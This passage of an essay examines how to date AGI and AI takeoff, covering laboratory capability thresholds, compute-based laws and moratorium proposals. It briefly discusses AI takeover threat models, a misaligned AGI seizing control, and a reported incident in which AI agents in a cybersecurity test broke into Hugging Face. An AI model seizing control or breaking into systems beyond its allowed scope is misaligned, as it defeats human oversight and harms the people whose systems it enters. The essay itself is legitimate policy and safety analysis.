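Capability also affects how much power it is safe to give an AI. Letting an AI run commands on a hospital's computers is riskier if it can find security flaws that nobody else knows about. So people who follow Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to limit AI's power still need to know roughly when AI will have such abilities.

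### Judging AGI afterwards

Narayanan and Kapoor sort definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a fatal flaw in each:

- **Impact.** OpenAI's definition, AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world. No laboratory test could show that a system meets it. However capable an AI is, it cannot do all of a medical researcher's job if society won't let it run large experiments on people.
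- **Internals.** Some researchers want AI that understands, reasons and learns as people do. These qualities are hard to observe, and AI systems tend to pass behavioural tests such as the Turing test without having them.
- **Behaviour.** Most definitions rely on test scores. Developers can then build systems that do well on the tests without being useful.

They conclude that people can only call a system AGI in retrospect, after seeing whether it transformed the world.

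That may be right about certifying a new model, but it doesn't prevent forecasting. In December 2008 the committee that dates American recessions announced that one had begun a year earlier. A good forecast of it in 2006 would still have helped a bank a great deal, and the bank could have set money aside without knowing which month the committee would choose. A definition of AGI by its impact works the same way. A company can't use it to determine whether the model it released this morning is AGI, but it does specify what to forecast.

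Narayanan has since made such a judgement in advance. In the keynote he agreed that AGI is already here in one sense, because he expects existing AI to transform the economy over a couple of decades even if the models stop improving. In the 2025 essay, he and Kapoor had said that whether a system will have this effect is still an open question when it is released. If his expectation is right, AI crossed an important threshold at some point in the past few years without anyone noticing when.

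### The exception for AI that improves itself

The 2025 essay also concedes that recursive self-improvement might speed up AI research without limit. AI as Normal Technology gives reasons to doubt this, such as the need to collect data from the real world, but allows that self-improvement could bring "some discontinuities in impact" and calls for early-warning systems. Narayanan and Kapoor add that definitions of AGI don't capture the danger, because AGI could come long before recursive self-improvement or long after it.

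Narayanan has kept the exception and given it more emphasis. He told the conference that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of this kind. He also separated four things that people often treat as one event: recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence. Like Toner, he said that a single word was good enough only while all of them were far away. He thinks a company could achieve recursive self-improvement in the laboratory without immediately putting people out of work. Superintelligence wouldn't automatically follow either, since a new medicine, for example, would still need years of clinical trials.

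In a note posted in September 2026, Narayanan argued that even complete automation of research tasks would not be a sudden break, because people would still do the work between those tasks, work that nobody can specify. But he thought that "full" recursive self-improvement, a closed loop without those people, could upset the balance of control between humans and AI. He said regulating it would be better than regulating superintelligence or limiting computing power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise warns that such a loop might increase the risk of humans losing control.

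A closed loop of this kind would be close to a milestone. It would happen inside a company, before any diffusion, and Narayanan wants governments to act on it. He and Cotra had already agreed on how people might see it coming. She asked whether he would change his mind if records from inside AI companies showed AI rapidly taking over team leadership, purchasing decisions and large sums of money. He said this would be very strong evidence and he supported making companies disclose such evidence.

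The exception brings back the problem of vague boundaries, though it doesn't make "AGI" a milestone. By Narayanan's own account, a company that claimed recursive self-improvement might mean that a model had suggested some adjustments to its own design, which a program then tested automatically. It might also mean that AI had replaced the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers around the world. A regulator would have to decide where between these two a company must stop.

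## When a takeoff or a transition period begins and ends

A regulator in that position has to locate only one vague boundary, but anyone estimating how long a takeoff will last has to locate both its start and its end. Uncertainty about either one makes the length uncertain. People also disagree about which events mark the start and end, and this disagreement often changes the estimate more than vagueness does.

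### What starts and stops the clock

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured a takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to radical superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the book, he called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. The speed affects which responses are possible, since a parliament could pass a law during a moderate takeoff but not during a fast one. The categories leave gaps, so a takeoff of three weeks has no label, but the bigger difficulty is deciding when a takeoff begins and ends. AI Impacts describes the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred as generally ambiguous, and Cotra writes in Planned Obsolescence that both "AGI" and "superintelligence" are "very slippery".

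*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) defines a slow takeoff without timing the takeoff itself. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output that doubles in four years grows by about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent today. The test is informative only if it requires the four-year interval to end before the one-year interval begins, because output that doubles within a year has also at least doubled over the four years ending at the same moment, unless it fell earlier in that period.

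In a report for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Tom Davidson measured takeoff by the share of work that AI could do. Takeoff begins when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and ends when it could readily automate all of them. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from the change and could complete it within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson calls the starting point "fairly arbitrary". One or two successes, such as self-driving cars, might be enough to reach 5 per cent, and by 50 per cent AI might already be transforming the world. An arbitrary threshold can still be exact, as 20 per cent is, and the borderline cases in this definition come from the word "readily".

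The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the future into stages, separated by milestones such as the Automated Coder and the later Superhuman AI Researcher. Lifland gives a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence follows within a year of the Automated Coder, and 60 per cent that it follows within three. But METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses "takeoff" for the time after the Superhuman AI Researcher. A reader who applied Lifland's odds to METR's interval would think Lifland expects a slower takeoff than he does.

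| | Clock starts | Clock stops | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Human-level machine intelligence | Radical superintelligence | Probably fast or moderate |
| Christiano | No clock: compares two doublings of world output | | Probably slow |
| Davidson | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks | AI could readily automate 100% | Median of 3 years |
| Lifland | Automated Coder | Superintelligence | 60% chance of under 3 years |

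One forecaster can consistently give several takeoff lengths, because each measures a different interval. Davidson's median is three years for tasks in the whole economy but five for tasks in AI research and development. He told 80,000 Hours that by the time AI can do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks in the wider economy, it may already do 40 or 50 per cent of those in AI research, so the research period starts earlier. He expects less than a year between AGI and superintelligence, an interval close to Bostrom's.

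### The length of a takeoff with two blurred ends

Suppose everyone agrees on which two events mark the start and end of a takeoff, but both events are vague. From 2026 to 2028, it is unclear whether the takeoff has started, and from 2030 to 2033, it is unclear whether it has ended. The takeoff could then have lasted anywhere from two years (2028 to 2030) to seven (2026 to 2033).

To get two years, however, someone has to be strict about the start and lenient about the end, which would often be inconsistent. If both ends depend on what AI can "readily" automate, a person who sets a high standard for the word at 20 per cent of tasks should apply the same standard at 100 per cent. This requirement is one of Fine's penumbral connections, and it rules out most of the range. A lenient reader dates the takeoff from 2026 to 2030 (four years), and a strict reader dates it from 2028 to 2033 (five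 years). If both dates move steadily as the standard rises, every standard in between gives a length between four and five years.

The start and end aren't always linked like this. If the takeoff starts when AI replaces programmers and ends when world output doubles in a year, using a strict standard for the first gives nobody a reason to use a strict standard for the second, so the full range of two to seven years remains.

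Even so, some claims are true however we make "begins" and "ends" precise: the takeoff was under way throughout 2029, it lasted at least two years, and it was not fast in Bostrom's sense. The claim that it lasted more than three years is sure to be true only if the standards for the two words vary together.

### Fast and slow at the same time

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* imagines an economy that takes 24 years to double, then 8, then 2, then 1. Davidson calls a step fast if the doubling time falls to a quarter or less of its previous value, and slow if it stays at half or more. By that standard, the step from 8 years to 2 is fast, the step from 2 to 1 is slow, and the step from 24 to 8 is neither. On Christiano's test, the whole history is slow, because the two-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling begins.

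The opposite can happen too. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a world in which AI develops gradually but hardly affects total output until it is about to transform the economy. Suppose that AI accounts for a thousandth of the economy and grows fivefold every year, while everything else grows by 3 per cent. World output then grows by 3, 5, 12, 44 and 145 per cent in successive years. It more than doubles in the fifth year after rising by only 75 per cent over the previous four, so the takeoff is fast on Christiano's test even though the AI industry grew at the same rate throughout.

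"Slow" can also mislead because a takeoff that economists would call slow may still be quick by ordinary standards. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares Davidson's three-year forecast to the face of Mount Everest, which rises gradually but is too steep to ski. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* proposes "smooth" and "sharp" instead. These words describe whether progress jumps and leave open how long it takes. They also avoid suggesting that a slow takeoff is far off. Davidson points out that if the difficulty of building AGI is held fixed, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner, because the weaker systems that come first do more to speed up research.

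How fast a takeoff appears also depends on how a person defines AGI. Suppose someone expects a mild form of AGI in 2027, a demanding form in 2034 and superintelligence in 2036. Their takeoff lasts nine years if they count from the mild form and two if they count from the demanding one. Cotra thinks people with the shortest timelines are especially likely to mean a mild form of AGI, which makes them appear to expect longer takeoffs than they do.

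She prefers to ask how many years of progress, at the old human pace, AI would bring each calendar year in physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robotics. She can ask this without deciding when superintelligence begins, and the answers distinguish between people who all say AGI is near. On one view, AI improves its own software for some months while physical technology barely changes, and then produces centuries' worth of inventions within months. On a slower view, AI must also automate the physical production of AI, including in chip factories, so the process takes years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff, only a modest change in the speed of research.

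### Kokotajlo's objection to economic output

Kokotajlo argues in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that economic output is only loosely connected to what he thinks matters, the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. More capable AI would cause both faster growth and the point of no return, but he sees no strong reason to expect them at the same time.

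The point of no return could easily come before the world economy accelerates. Economic acceleration might require new factories and robots, which take years to build, whereas a political or military takeover might be quicker. An AI that cost a million dollars a day to run couldn't replace many office workers, but it might still be worth the money as the power behind a political faction. Rival countries might also keep their best systems to themselves, so that little of the technology reached the market. Kokotajlo grants that the economy might accelerate first, but he argues that the mere possibility of a wide gap between the two events makes output a poor guide to the point of no return.

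Davidson accepts much of this. In his growth model, even unlimited cognitive labour would raise output only about fourfold until there was more physical capital or better technology, because thinking cannot replace physical inputs such as the materials in a house. He therefore distinguishes a takeoff in capabilities from a takeoff in effects, and says either could be faster. Regulations might spread the effects over decades, or they might suppress them almost completely until a misaligned AGI seized control, in which case the effects would arrive more suddenly than the capabilities had.

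Kokotajlo's alternative, the point of no return, is also vague, because he expects it to be an extended period in which people gradually lose influence. It is more relevant to forecasters than output, but its date is less well defined.

The order of two changes is often clearer than the date of either. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI* (2025) contrasts a "silent" intelligence explosion, which begins while AI has had only modest effects on the world, with a "turbocharged economy", in which AI speeds up growth and research well before the explosion. It may be impossible to say in which month the explosion or the economic speedup began, but if they began five years apart and each start is blurred by one year, their order is still certain. The two paths call for different preparations, because on the silent path AGI arrives in a world with today's institutions, whereas in a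 turbocharged economy governments and companies have already had years to adapt.

### How self-improvement lost its starting moment

Ord gave 80,000 Hours a short history of the idea that AI could improve itself. It shows why people can now disagree about whether the process has begun.

The mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could outdo any person and, in Ord's account, the entire research community. Because it would also be better at building AI, it would build a second machine, which would build a third, and so on. Human researchers would have to build the first machine without help from this process. The intelligence explosion would start with a recognisable event, when the first machine began work on its successor, even though there might be borderline cases of outdoing the research community.

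Around 2000, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that the first system could be well below human level if it was good at improving its own code. In Ord's retelling, somebody sets the program to run on its own source code in a loop and presses return, and it might improve itself a thousand times over the next day. A log file would record the second this began.

Today, companies with thousands of human researchers use AI for a growing share of their work. Ord's early example is a DeepMind system that found a slightly faster way to multiply matrices, which perhaps made the next generation of chips a tiny bit faster. AI coding tools later took on much more of the work. AI's contribution starts small and could increase until AI mainly drives the research, without any single keystroke that marks the start of a takeoff.

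Bostrom used the term "crossover" for the point after which a system's own actions are the main cause of its further improvement. *Superintelligence 6* gives an example of a company that improves itself but is far from this point. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working time searching, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement comes about 1.0005 times as fast. This feedback is real but negligible. If any feedback at all counted as the start of self-improvement, self-improvement would have started long before language models.

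"Main cause" is difficult to apply when people and AI work together. Suppose a research project would take people ten years alone or two years with AI, and AI alone would never finish it. If they work together, AI saves 80 per cent of the time, which makes it seem like the main cause, but there would be no result without the people. Better records of who did what wouldn't show how to divide the credit.

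Ord thinks the gradual version is somewhat safer, because people can inspect each system and correct mistakes along the way. He also thinks it probably won't lead to an intelligence explosion. He says even instantaneous programming might not change AI timelines much if progress depends on major new ideas that AI can't supply. Even if AI replaced every human research skill, progress might level off instead of accelerating. AI could therefore have begun to improve itself without a takeoff having begun.

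### Claims that the takeoff has started

Sam Altman wrote in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that "the takeoff has started". He pointed to systems that were smarter than people in many ways, to the hundreds of millions of people who used ChatGPT, and to scientists who said that AI had made them two or three times as productive. He also said that AI was already helping OpenAI with its research, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". He distinguished this from a system that rewrites its own code without human help.

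The number of users is evidence of adoption, which can grow without any acceleration in research. The scientists' reports are more relevant, but they are weak evidence. A month after Altman's essay, METR published a trial in which experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, although it had made them 19 per cent slower. Altman also described progress as one smooth curve. That is compatible with a takeoff having started, but no point on the curve marks the start, so another person could put it in 2022 or 2028.

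Laboratories made more specific claims in 2026. In January, Amodei wrote in "The Adolescence of Technology" that AI was writing much of Anthropic's code and had already substantially sped up the company's work on its next models. He thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successors autonomously. In February, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model that was "instrumental in creating itself", citing its staff's use of early versions to debug the model's training, manage its deployment and diagnose test results. Both companies were describing AI that helps people build AI. Neither said that AI was doing this work without people, and OpenAI's target of a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 implies that it was not.

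METR's later estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up is better evidence, because it comes from an outside evaluator and measures the speed of progress instead of listing tasks. But if AI doubles the pace of research and the pace then holds steady, few people would call that a takeoff.

By December 2026, the answer to "Has it started?" depended on the clock:

- On Bostrom's, it depends on whether current AI is human-level, which is the same dispute as the one over whether AGI has arrived.
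- On Davidson's, AI would have to be able to add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output if companies used it wherever it paid. Sales figures can't settle this, because his definition allows a year for reorganising the work. Much of the doubt is ignorance, which trials in workplaces could reduce.
- On Lifland's, it had not started, because his group was still forecasting the Automated Coder's arrival.
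- On Christiano's test, world output showed no sign of a four-year doubling. But if output turns out to double between 2026 and 2030, people will be able to say in 2030 that the interval was already under way.

Altman's claim is therefore defensible on a loose definition but false on a strict one. He gave no definition, so his readers couldn't tell which he meant.

### The Precipice and crunch time

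Some writers name a period and give it a purpose, which makes its boundaries easier to judge. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord uses the title for the period in which humanity is able to destroy itself but not yet wise enough to avoid the risk. He starts it with the first atomic test in July 1945. The real start is less exact than that date, because the United States had only a handful of bombs that summer, far too few to wipe out humanity. Somebody could reasonably start the period in the 1950s, with the hydrogen bomb, or later still, when arsenals had grown into the thousands.

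The Precipice ends in catastrophe or in what Ord calls existential security, when the risk of catastrophe is low and stays low. Any survivors would easily recognise a catastrophe. Security is much harder to recognise, because "low" is vague and "stays low" depends on later events. For example, a new weapon might raise the risk again after fifty quiet years. Ord expects the whole period to last no more than a few centuries, so disagreeing by ten or twenty years about when it began makes little difference to its length.

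Cotra's "crunch time" is much shorter. She told Wiblin that it runs from when AI automates AI research to when uncontrollably powerful superintelligence arrives, and might last a year or less. The leading AI companies rely on this window in their safety plans, because they intend to switch large amounts of AI labour from making AI smarter to making it safe. None has committed to switching a particular share.

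Even slight vagueness about when a transition begins is a serious problem if the transition is short. Cotra would watch, among other signs, the share of changes to a company's code that AI both writes and reviews. If this share rises from 10 to 90 per cent over nine months, people could argue for most of that time about whether AI has automated the research. In a twelve-month window, they might still be arguing when only a few months remain.

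### Is the way out vaguer than the way in?

Ord's hikers found both edges of the cloud equally hard to locate, though they eventually agreed that they had left it. At first, the end of an AI takeoff seems harder to date than its beginning. In the AI Futures Project's model, the last stage ends as AI approaches the limits of intelligence. A curve that levels off towards a limit never reaches it, so someone has to decide whether 90 or 99 per cent of the way is close enough. The end is also further from anything people have seen, so they have fewer clear cases to compare it with.

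But fast progress shortens the time AI spends in a borderline zone, as it does with AGI. Suppose the zone at each end of a takeoff is 1 unit of capability wide, and AI gains half a unit a year at the start and 4 units a year at the end. People could then argue for two years about whether the takeoff had started, but for only three months about whether it was over. If progress instead slows near the end, the argument about the end could last much longer than the one about the start. Ord notes that most people expect progress to flatten eventually, so the length of the argument about the end depends heavily on whether the chosen endpoint comes before or after the flattening.

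Historians have had the same trouble with the Industrial Revolution. T. S. Ashton dated it in the title of his book, *The Industrial Revolution, 1760–1830*. The economist W. W. Rostow, who used the word "take-off" for economies long before anyone used it for AI, dated Britain's take-off to 1783–1802, mainly by a rise in investment. Eric Hobsbawm placed the start of the revolution somewhere between 1780 and 1800, but he found the end much vaguer. He thought it senseless to ask when the revolution was complete, because constant change had become normal. All three would agree that it had begun by 1800.

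Other measures move the start by a century or more. Kokotajlo chose 1700 as the first date at which an observer of world output would have noticed a new, faster kind of growth. European powers already ruled most of the Americas by then, which suggested to him that a decisive change in power can come before it appears in the economic figures. A commenter replied that the figures had been changing too. The population of what is now the United Kingdom grew by 0.14 per cent a year between 1000 and 1500, which was already fast by historical standards, and by 0.39 per cent between 1500 and 1700. Kokotajlo conceded that the case supported him less than he had thought. They disagreed about which statistics to trust and which change to measure, and a more precise definition of "begin" would not have settled either question.

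These dates matter for AI because one common definition of transformative AI requires a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Davidson gives the example of a roughly tenfold increase in economic growth. By the historical estimates he uses, world output doubled every 539 years in the period up to 1500, every 223 years from then until 1820, and every 33 years between 1870 and 1913. Growth in the last period was about sixteen times as fast as in the first, but less than seven times as fast as in the second. So whether the Industrial Revolution meets the tenfold standard depends on when one thinks the transition began.

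AI Impacts searched the historical record for times when world output doubled in some number of years without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found such jumps only before 3000 BC. On Christiano's scale, the Industrial Revolution was therefore a slow takeoff, whichever dates a historian gives it.

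## Choosing when to act if no single step is decisive

Historians can keep arguing about when the Industrial Revolution began, but people who run AI companies or write laws have to act before anyone agrees on when an AI transition started. The tolerance premise can easily become an excuse for not taking precautions. A company might reason that waiting one more month to tighten security won't make the difference, but it could reason the same way next month. It might also release its next model with the same safeguards because the model is only slightly stronger than the last, which did no harm. If the company accepts this reasoning every time, it will never tighten its security or strengthen its safeguards.

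The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes two everyday examples from Dorothy Edgington. In the "mañana paradox", someone has to do an unwelcome task eventually, but it never matters whether they do it today or tomorrow. In the dieter's paradox, nobody cares about the weight they would gain from one more chocolate.

Sometimes each step carries a small risk of its own. Suppose each of 50 model releases has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster. No single release looks reckless, but the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent.

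### The self-torturer

The best-known philosophical version is Quinn's (1990) *The puzzle of the self-torturer*. A person wears a device that passes an electric current through the body. As *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) describes it, the device has settings numbered from 0 to 1,000, and neighbouring settings feel the same. The person can move up one setting at a time, for a large payment each time, but can never go back down.

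In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman set the payment at $100,000 for each step. Each step seems worth taking because it brings a lot of money and no noticeable increase in pain. But after 1,000 steps, the self-torturer has $100 million, is in unbearable pain, and would gladly give all the money back to return to the start. Quinn thought most people resemble the self-torturer. He mentions eating, smoking and idleness in a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013).

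One response is that some of the steps are bad bargains even though they don't feel like it. If the last hundred steps together do more harm than $10 million can make up for, then on average each does more harm than $100,000 can make up for. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy suggest that the self-torturer could detect the harm by trying the settings many times in different orders and describing the pain each time. The self-torturer might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time and the next 4 per cent of the time, which is evidence that the second hurts slightly more.

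Tenenbaum and Raffman aren't satisfied, partly because this would also rule out steps that are fine in isolation. They imagine Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the pain at one of the device's middle settings. Researchers offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. It seems he should accept, even if a self-torturer at the same level of pain ought to stop.

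Who is right matters little for decisions about AI, because both sides think the self-torturer must stop well before the last setting, and neither identifies the exact setting at which to stop. The averaging argument does show that the claim "one more step makes no difference" is often false. A slightly stronger model may add a real risk that is too small for any test to detect.

### Projects that no single step ruins

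Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution depends on what they call *vague projects*, which are not complete at any definite moment. Writing a book is one. An author who puts down the newspaper on a Sunday afternoon to get back to work could have read one more article and still finished the book. The same is true of any article on any afternoon, but an author who always reads one more will never finish.

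They contrast this with buying milk on the way home past seven shops. The shopper can skip any of the first six, but someone who has skipped all six must stop at the seventh. An author never faces a last chance like this. They conclude that a pattern of actions can be irrational even if no single action in it is. An author has to work often enough, and so may work at moments when reading the newspaper would be more enjoyable and would not harm the book. Likewise, the self-torturer has to keep life reasonably free of pain, and so may refuse a payment that would be worth taking in isolation.

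Critics doubt that this requires a new theory of rational choice. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) objects that people writing a book want it to be as good as possible given what else they want to do, rather than aiming for some vague level of "good enough". Their aim is therefore a matter of degree, and each hour of work helps a little. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, argues that Tenenbaum and Raffman's case against orthodox theory can't succeed if such projects are just further examples of the sorites paradox, and that it fails for most vague projects and for the self-torturer.

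Preparing for advanced AI resembles both writing the book and buying the milk. Building a field of safety research is like writing a book, since no single month of work is essential. Securing a model before somebody steals it is more like buying milk, except that the company doesn't know how many chances it has left, and there may well be a last one that nobody will recognise at the time.

### A line fixed in advance

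The usual remedy is to choose a stopping point beforehand and keep to it. In Michael Bratman's account, the self-torturer plans to stop at, say, setting 25. At that setting, the self-torturer wants to go one further, but expects that abandoning this plan would lead to abandoning the next one too, and eventually to setting 1,000. Duncan MacIntosh suggests picking a stopping point at random from the roughly safe settings.

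Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what is wrong with planning to stop at 25 but stopping at 26. The pain feels the same, the self-torturer is $100,000 richer, and a rational person can stop at 26 or 30 without any plan, just as people stop browsing the web in time to finish a memo. This objection is good when one person controls every step, but weaker for a company, where managers change, investors press for releases and rivals watch. Once the company has passed 25, its staff and rivals have little reason to believe it will stop at 30.

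An arbitrary line can be rational because it doesn't have to mark the point where danger begins. It only has to come early enough, and people have to keep to it. Suppose that harm becomes plausible when a model scores 70 on some scale, that tests can understate a score by 5 points, that models gain 2 points a month, and that installing safeguards takes six months. The line then has to be no higher than

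70 − 5 − (2 × 6) = 53

A company could choose 50 even though it would have no good reason to prefer 50 to 51, because both are early enough and they are only half a month apart. But if progress doubled to 4 points a month, the highest safe line would fall to 41, and a company that had chosen 50 would act too late. The starting figure of 70 is also vague, so a cautious company would use the lowest reasonable figure.

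Even a well-placed line can fail in three ways. People may move it when it becomes inconvenient, as the self-torturer is tempted to do at 25. Rivals may go as close to it as they can without crossing it. And the line usually depends on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the danger, and the proxy may stop tracking the danger.

### Laboratories' capability thresholds

AI companies have drawn lines of this kind for themselves. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers specify in advance which capabilities would pose intolerable risks without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

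Anthropic had a threshold like this when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. It activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which make it harder to steal a model or to get its help with such weapons, although it had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It acted because, unlike with every earlier model, it could not clearly rule this out, and it said it might relax the safeguards if they proved unnecessary. Two months later, OpenAI took a similar precaution with ChatGPT agent, without definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

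A rule triggered by doubt makes sense when the burden of safeguards is much smaller than the harm they might prevent. If the harm from leaving a dangerous model unprotected would be 50 times the burden of the safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent that harm, they are worthwhile whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1 in 50. A company that waited until danger was more likely than not would wait far too long. The case for such a rule is stronger if the company can remove the safeguards later.

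There is also no sharp line between enough doubt and too little, since no test rules out a danger completely. But people will disagree about whether there is enough doubt before they disagree about whether the model has crossed the threshold, and a mistake at that earlier stage does less damage.

The thresholds for AI's ability to do AI research are harder to apply. Anthropic's policy in force in May 2025 contained two. One was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The other was the ability to speed up AI progress enough to fit two average years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Anthropic measured this progress in *effective compute*, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms. It put the average growth at about 35-fold a year, so two years' growth in one would be roughly 1,000-fold.

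OpenAI's framework of April 2025 also has two levels. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. One way to reach the "Critical" level is to produce a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time such an improvement took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

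Applying these figures takes judgement, even though they look exact. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it concluded that the model fell short of doubling the pace of progress, mainly because staff who used it every day did not think it was close to replacing their research colleagues. By November, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. METR's baseline differs from the one in Anthropic's policy, so this estimate does not establish whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. But it is close enough to the threshold that the answer depends on how much of the speedup is attributed to people.

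The companies also decide for themselves whether they have crossed the threshold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI itself performs and giving independent evaluators access to internal data, which would help outsiders check. Outsiders would still need to agree on what share of the work is too much.

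Both companies have also allowed themselves to move their lines. OpenAI's framework lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards, and told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. That may well be a good reason, but it applies to every future line too, so a company that accepts it can promise to stop only on the condition that its rivals also stop.

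### The line at 10²⁶ operations

Legislators have preferred a number that anyone with the records can check. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same threshold. The threshold serves as a proxy for capability, because for years the most capable models were usually those that took the most computing to train, but it doesn't mark the exact point at which a model becomes dangerous.

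On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). This is a reason to doubt that the 10²⁶ threshold still works. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, noted that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more. If they did, Anthropic would still count as a frontier developer, but several of its strong models would not count as frontier models.

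According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in ability came from better algorithms, and that rules relying only on the 10²⁶ FLOPs threshold did not cover the Hugging Face incident. In that incident, in July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models.

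Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently. Anthropic is therefore unlikely to have been deliberately keeping its models just under the old threshold. The proxy seems to have become less accurate without anyone trying to evade it.

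A lower threshold would also become outdated. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability sixfold every year, a tenfold reduction in the threshold makes up for only about fifteen months of progress. Legislators would have to keep lowering it, and each time it would cover more small developers whose models are harmless.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting in January 2027, whether to update the law's definitions. This differs from a company changing its own threshold, because the department gains nothing by letting a particular model through.

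OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another proxy, *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would set limits based partly on this loss and promise not to cross each one until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Unlike a limit on computing, a limit on loss accounts for better algorithms in this first stage. But Kaplan points out that the loss doesn't depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do.

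A sharp rule works best when many parties have to follow it, they don't trust one another's judgement, and misclassifying a case does little damage. It is a reasonable way to decide who must publish a safety framework, because including a harmless model mostly just creates paperwork. It works badly as the only protection against dangerous models, because a model can be well below the threshold and still be dangerous. The European Union's AI Act handles this better. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but lets the developer argue otherwise and lets the European Commission designate models below the threshold.

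### Where a moratorium would draw its line

Ord has signed a public statement calling for a moratorium on superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, reports that the statement uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that would "significantly outperform" every person at "essentially all" kinds of cognitive work. The policy writer Dean Ball objected that any workable version of such a policy "would not feel nice to sign". A moratorium would require turning "significantly" and "essentially all" into rules about what companies may do, and people who accept the statement's wording may disagree about those rules.

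Ord told 80,000 Hours that the statement was meant to begin that work. People can first agree that they don't want to go to the end of the road, and then debate how far along it to travel. He thought that anyone who keeps asking "why not one step further" is missing the point, and added, "There are people who will just walk right off the cliff." This is the self-torturer's problem, and Ord gives the standard answer, that a line can be somewhat arbitrary as long as everyone agrees on it and can check it. But he hasn't chosen the line. Asked what a moratorium should cover, he said "bottom line is I don't know" and gave several options:

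- **A capability ceiling.** Companies would stop if their AI reached a level some way above today's.
- **A speed limit.** Companies could increase capability only by a certain amount each year.
- **A computing limit.** Companies could use only so much computing, or so many tokens (the chunks of text that a model processes), to automate AI research.

A speed limit gives people time to learn from weaker systems, which Ord thinks matters because societies are bad at regulating technologies they haven't yet seen. But it doesn't prevent superintelligence. If danger begins 30 points above today's level and the limit is 10 points a year, AI can still reach that level in three years. A ceiling does rule out superintelligence, but somebody has to measure capability, which raises the same difficulties as the companies' own thresholds. A computing limit is the easiest of the three to check, but also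 the most likely to become outdated.

Ord said in July that he had generally favoured computing thresholds, because they are easier to write into law and inspect. Kaplan's figures are a problem for that view. As backslashN argues, many proposals for international agreements assume inspectors can watch every computer cluster large enough to train a dangerous model. If strong models need less computing than people thought, clusters too small to attract inspectors may soon be enough to train a dangerous one.

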